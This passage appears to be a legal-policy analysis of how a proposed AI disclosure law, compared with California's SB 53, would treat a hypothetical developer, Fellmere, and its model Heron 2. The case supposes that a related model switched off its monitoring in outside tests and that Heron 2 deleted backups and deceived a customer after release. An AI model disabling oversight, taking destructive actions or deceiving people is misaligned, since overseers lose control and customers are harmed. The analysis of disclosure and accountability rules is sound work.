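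The penalty would depend on the results of the remaining grading. Suppose the final figure is 23 percent and Fellmere needs three weeks to strengthen its safeguards. If Heron 2 earns $15 million a week, those weeks are worth $45 million, and a court could double that to $90 million for a knowing omission. If the final figure is 19 percent, the certificate was still defective on March 9, but the result wouldn't have required any repair, so Fellmere would owe only the minimum fine.

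Under SB 53 alone, Fellmere could argue that it had no finished assessment to summarise. The state might answer that calling biological risk "low" was a half-truth. Fellmere would say that it made the statement in good faith and expected the figure to fall. The manager's decision to stop the grading would make this defence hard to believe, but without audits the state might never learn of it. Even if the state won, SB 53's $1 million cap would apply.

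This case also exposes a loophole in the draft. If the law required the biology test, Fellmere could claim to have "run" it, since the model had answered all 300 questions. The certificate should say "completed" instead, so that Fellmere would have to finish grading before it signed. Only tests the law didn't require could then be unfinished at release.

### The outside tester's draft

The tester's email arrived five days before the release, so Fellmere had the result, and the word "draft" doesn't excuse leaving it out. Readers should know that a closely related model switched off its monitoring, though Fellmere might object that the tester used an earlier version. The card could explain that and, if true, add that the released version passed 200 new trials.

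The tester is most likely to notice the gap, since it can compare the card with its own report. A non-disclosure agreement might stop it from telling anyone, so the statute should let testers speak to the auditors despite such agreements. The state would need the email and evidence that the result was significant. If the safety team had read the email and left the result out anyway, the omission would be knowing. If the tester had withheld the finding after Fellmere asked in writing for all its findings, the certificate would remain valid.

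Under SB 53 alone, Fellmere must describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and naming the tester and the subjects the tester studied would probably be enough. Omitting the three trials would be misleading only if the card also claimed something like "Heron 2 respects monitoring".

### The engineer's warning

The engineer described an observation and asked for a delay, so the message is a safety-relevant fact and the certificate is defective. Whether anyone acted badly depends on the search. Suppose the chief operating officer asked the product team for its warnings and the team leader, who had missed the message, honestly reported none. The officer told the truth, and Fellmere would only have to issue a correction and re-examine its conclusions about biological risk. But if the search had skipped the product team because it was known for complaining, the omission would be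 reckless and Fellmere could face the larger penalty.

The short check would probably miss a chat message. A full audit might find it, but only a quarter of releases get one at random, so the state might depend on the engineer coming forward. The state would then have to show that the message was in the company's files before 9 a.m. on March 9. To get a penalty, it would also have to use Fellmere's record of the search to prove recklessness.

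SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it doesn't require a developer to publish the employees' warnings. If the card described the filter without claiming that it worked in every language, Fellmere might not have broken the law.

The warning matters more alongside the biology result. If the model gives serious help in 22 percent of cases without safeguards, and the filter misses a fifth of dangerous requests in Finnish, then roughly 4 percent of those Finnish requests might produce serious help. This crude estimate comes from small samples and assumes the two rates are independent. Still, anyone who saw both facts would want Fellmere to fix the filter. Under the *Singer* rule, Fellmere would have to present the two facts together.

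### The failure found after release

The deleted backups don't make the March 9 certificate defective, because Fellmere didn't learn of the failure until March 19. It owes nothing if it publishes a dated correction by Friday, April 2. If it stays silent, the customer can easily expose it. To impose a penalty for breaking the duty to correct, the state would need to prove only that Fellmere knew of the failure, that the failure was significant and that the deadline had passed.

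The case would change if auditors found the same behavior in a February test log that nobody at Fellmere had opened. A reasonable search would have found it, so the certificate would have been defective from the start, and publishing by April 2 wouldn't cure the defect. Fellmere would then have to show that its search was serious.

Under SB 53 alone, Fellmere could probably keep quiet about the failure. The incident rule wouldn't apply, because the failure injured nobody, fell far short of a catastrophe and deceived a customer rather than Fellmere. SB 53 would require a new transparency report if Fellmere substantially modified the model, but not just because a customer had found a dangerous flaw in the existing one. GSA's seven-day notice wouldn't clearly help government customers either, because it applies when a model changes, and Heron 2 had been able to delete backups since it went on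 sale.
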